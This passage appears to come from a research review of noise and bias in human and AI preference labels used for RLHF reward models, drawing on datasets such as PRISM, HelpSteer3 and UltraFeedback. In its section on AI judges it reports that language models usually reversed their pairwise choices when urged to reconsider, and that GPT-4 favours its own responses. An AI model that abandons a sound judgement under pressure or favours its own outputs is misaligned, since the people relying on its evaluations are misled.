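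Similarity judgements are steadier. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. When they saw a pair again in reverse order, their new rating was always within one point of the old one. Ratings from two different people were within one point of each other on 78% to 84% of pairs. Much of the disagreement about similarity therefore seems to come from lasting differences between people. A preference also requires deciding how much each difference matters, and that decision may be what changes from day to day.

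Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, searched existing datasets for people who had scored the same or nearly the same item twice. In PRISM, where people score chatbot responses, the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 20% of 683 such cases. The 20% figure is uncertain because the paper also reports an average difference of 23.7 points, which is hard to reconcile with 80% of the pairs differing by less than 15.

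In 44 of these cases, the response was identical both times. One person gave a routine greeting scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues attribute 57% of the 44 cases to people who had no real preference, 32% to preferences formed on the spot, 9% to problems such as misreading, and 2% to genuine but unsettled views. These percentages apply only to the inconsistent scores. A changed score also does not necessarily reverse a comparison, because someone who scores more generously one day may still rank two responses in the same order.

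Rewording a prompt can also change how people rate it. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of prompts with the same meaning. On these, 16.7% of judges' paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One judge gave 100 to a request to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version.

### Choices swapped in secret

Wu tested whether people notice when a record shows the opposite of what they chose. Each of the 50 participants made 20 choices. After half of them, a page displayed the chosen response and asked for a justification. On four trials per person, the page instead displayed the rejected response under a heading stating that the participant had chosen it. Participants noticed 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 noticed none.

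In 34.5% of the swaps, the participant's justification matched the response they had chosen, so these people apparently had a reason and remembered it. In 21%, it matched the response on the page, and in 35.5% it was too vague to match either. The experiment therefore doesn't show that 91% of preferences are arbitrary. It also doesn't measure a flip rate, because participants made their choices before the swap.

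It suggests that asking for a written reason is a poor way to catch labels recorded the wrong way round. Showing both responses on the justification page, as annotation platforms often do, might make such errors easier to spot.

### Labels flagged by software

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* estimates noise with Cleanlab, an open-source tool. Cleanlab compares each label with the prediction of a model trained on other examples and flags the label if the model confidently predicts a different one.

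| Dataset | Source of labels | Share flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 38.97% |
| SHP | People | 47.77% |

A flagged label is hard to predict from the others, but it isn't necessarily wrong. If 60% of judges like short answers to a certain kind of question, Cleanlab may flag the labels of the other 40%. Cleanlab can also miss real errors, because if every judge overlooks the same factual mistake, the model learns to predict the wrong labels that result. The share of flagged labels can therefore be higher or lower than the share of wrong ones.

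The high figure for HH-RLHF probably also comes from splitting up the pairs. The 321,600 HH-RLHF examples are exactly twice the number of training pairs, so the method seems to treat each response alone, counting every preferred one as good and every rejected one as bad. Suppose judges correctly prefer a response of quality 9 to one of quality 8, and a response of quality 3 to one of quality 2. The labels then mark 9 and 3 as good and 8 and 2 as bad. A model that judges by quality would call 9 and 8 good and 3 and 2 bad, so it would contradict half the labels even though the judges made no mistakes. The three datasets with low rates contain ratings of single responses, which don't have this problem.

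SHP's rate is close to 50%, which is how often a model that had learned nothing would contradict the labels. The rate may reflect how little the model could predict from a response alone rather than how often people chose wrongly.

### The UltraFeedback scoring bug

UltraFeedback shows how an automatic process can produce errors that a flip rate can't describe. In *UltraFeedback* (2023), GPT-4 critiqued responses to more than 60,000 instructions and scored each response on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. The data also included an overall score, which the developers of the Zephyr chatbot used to choose the preferred responses.

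Argilla, a company that makes data-labelling software, sorted the preferred responses by overall score and read some of those at the top. Several had the maximum score of 10 despite a very negative critique. Argilla traced the problem to about 2,000 examples. A bad response with a score of 10 is preferred to almost any alternative, so the bug reversed some of the clearest comparisons. Reversals of this kind did the most damage in the simulated-robot experiments.

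Argilla then replaced the overall score with the average of the separate ratings. According to Argilla's *Introducing Notus*, this changed the preferred response in about 30,000 of 63,000 examples. Wu attributes these changes to the bug, but the known faulty examples are far too few to explain them, so most must come from the new scoring rule. The preferred response on nearly half the prompts therefore depended on how developers combined the same AI judge's scores.

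Two preference labels can contradict each other without either being a mistake. *Helpful or Safe* points out that reducing UltraFeedback's ratings to one preferred response forces a choice between helpfulness and safety whenever the two conflict.

### How developers collect and clean labels

NVIDIA describes how it collected labels for the 40,476 response pairs in HelpSteer3-Preference. Its contractors recruited over 6,400 judges, with relevant degrees for science questions, work experience for programming, and fluency for other languages. Three to five people judged each pair. They chose from six options, ranging from "much better" to "slightly better" for each response, and wrote a sentence or two of justification. They could reject both responses as invalid but could not declare a tie.

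Wang and colleagues score these options as −3, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3. They drop any pair that a judge called invalid, keep the three labels that agree most, and discard the pair if those three still differ by more than 2. The final label is the average of the three, rounded to a whole number. They publish pairs whose final label is zero but don't train reward models on them.

Together, these rules remove every contradiction within a pair, so the three labels on each training pair all point in the same direction. Labels of 2 and −1 are 3 apart, so the only opposing labels that can survive are 1 and −1. Any three labels that mix 1 and −1 average one third or minus one third, which rounds to zero.

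Some of these unanimous pairs began as close votes. If three of five judges give a 2 and the other two give −2, the filter keeps only the three 2s, so a 3 to 2 split enters training as a clear preference. This makes the training labels look cleaner but removes the contradictions that would keep a fitted reward gap small.

The filter also explains the high agreement that Wang and colleagues report, a weighted kappa of 0.89. They credit strict recruitment and quality control as well as filtering, but the figure covers only labels selected for their agreement. Agreement among HelpSteer2's unfiltered labels was 0.39, although those judges scored each response separately.

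Filtering can also mislead later research. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tests whether strong preferences in HelpSteer3 predict the choice of a judge whose label is withheld. When the remaining judges favored the same response, that judge agreed with them 100% of the time if their preferences were strong or moderate, and 96.35% of the time if they were weak. But the filter had already removed any pair in which one of the three published labels had a strength of 2 or 3 and another favored the opposite response. The three-day retest is smaller but gives cleaner evidence that strong preferences are more reliable.

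Strength ratings also depend on who manages the judges. One contractor's labels for HelpSteer3 cluster at "better" in both directions, while another's cluster around slight preferences and ties. Wang and colleagues suggest that the contractors trained their judges differently or that the second had easier prompts. A fitting rule that turns stated strength into a margin would treat this gap between contractors as a difference in response quality.

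In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, judges could declare a tie, and the researchers removed 151 of 972 judgements for failed attention checks and similar problems. Because slight preferences had proved unstable, they trained and tested their reward model only on pairs with a "much better" label, which left 291. This discards many unreliable labels but leaves the model without examples of close pairs.

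#### AI judges

AI judges are more consistent with one another than people are. In *TaP*, language models agreed with each other more than 90% of the time, compared with nearly 80% for people. A model and a person agreed around 80% of the time, and 90% in the best case. But models that share training data may share mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. Wang and colleagues note that GPT-4 tends to prefer its own responses and those of models trained to write like it.

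AI choices can also be easy to overturn. Wu asked fifteen language models to judge pairs from HH-RLHF, then falsely told them that they had chosen the other response. Nine almost always corrected the error. But when Wu described their choice correctly and urged them to reconsider, the median model reversed its choice 91.4% of the time.

### Testing the assumption of random flips

A model with a single flip rate assumes that every comparison has a right answer and that errors are independent and equally likely on every pair. The measurements contradict all three assumptions to some extent, but they are often too coarse to show how much these violations matter.

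When three experts labelled pairs of research reports, two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of pairs. Each label may have a 17% chance of being wrong, or the experts may always agree on 43% of the pairs and choose at random on the other 57%. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

| Prediction | Every label is wrong 17% of the time | Coin tosses on 57% of pairs |
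| --- | --- | --- |
| Two experts agree | 71% | 71% |
| Three experts agree | 57% | 57% |
| Four experts split evenly | 12% | 21% |
| Best possible accuracy on one expert's labels | 83% | 71% |
| Best possible accuracy on the majority of three | 92% | 71% |

Three labels per pair can't show whether judges disagree because they pick at random on evenly matched pairs or because they make scattered mistakes. With only two options, the rate at which two judges agree already determines the share of unanimous pairs, so that share adds no information. A fourth label would help. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* treats 71.4% as a practical upper limit for any model trained on these labels, which is correct if the disagreement comes from random picks but too low if it comes from scattered mistakes.

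The truth is probably in between, since agreement varied by subject and people in the retest changed slight preferences more often than strong ones. This pattern contradicts a uniform flip rate but fits the Bradley-Terry model, which predicts more disagreement on close pairs.

Errors that many labels share are a bigger problem, because collecting more labels doesn't average them out. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of annotator disagreement, separates random variation from systematic variation because a model can learn only the systematic kind. Some systematic habits are easy to neutralise. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), which collected aesthetic judgements, one judge picked the first option 52.8% of the time and another 70.0%. If developers randomise the order, the habit of picking the first option favours no particular kind of response.

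Beliefs about the system are harder to neutralise. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) showed in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* that priming people to think differently about an agent's abilities changed their preferences. Their example is a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. Judges who trust the car to drive well may prefer the cliff road, while others may prefer the safer one. If the instructions make every judge overestimate the car, the labels will be consistent but lead to a dangerous policy.

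Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inconsistent judges' ratings are skewed in one direction. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the judges rated prompts as less harmful, by an average of 13.2 points out of 100. Removing highly inconsistent judges changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful in 18.6% of cases.

Part of that effect may come from the rating scale. A judge who scores almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent, while one who answers at random averages about 50, which looks permissive if most of the prompts are harmful. Removing a large group of judges at random would also change some close majorities. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic and psychological traits explained little of the inconsistency, so developers could not screen for it in advance. The researchers leave open whether filtering out inconsistent judges would produce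 a better reward model.
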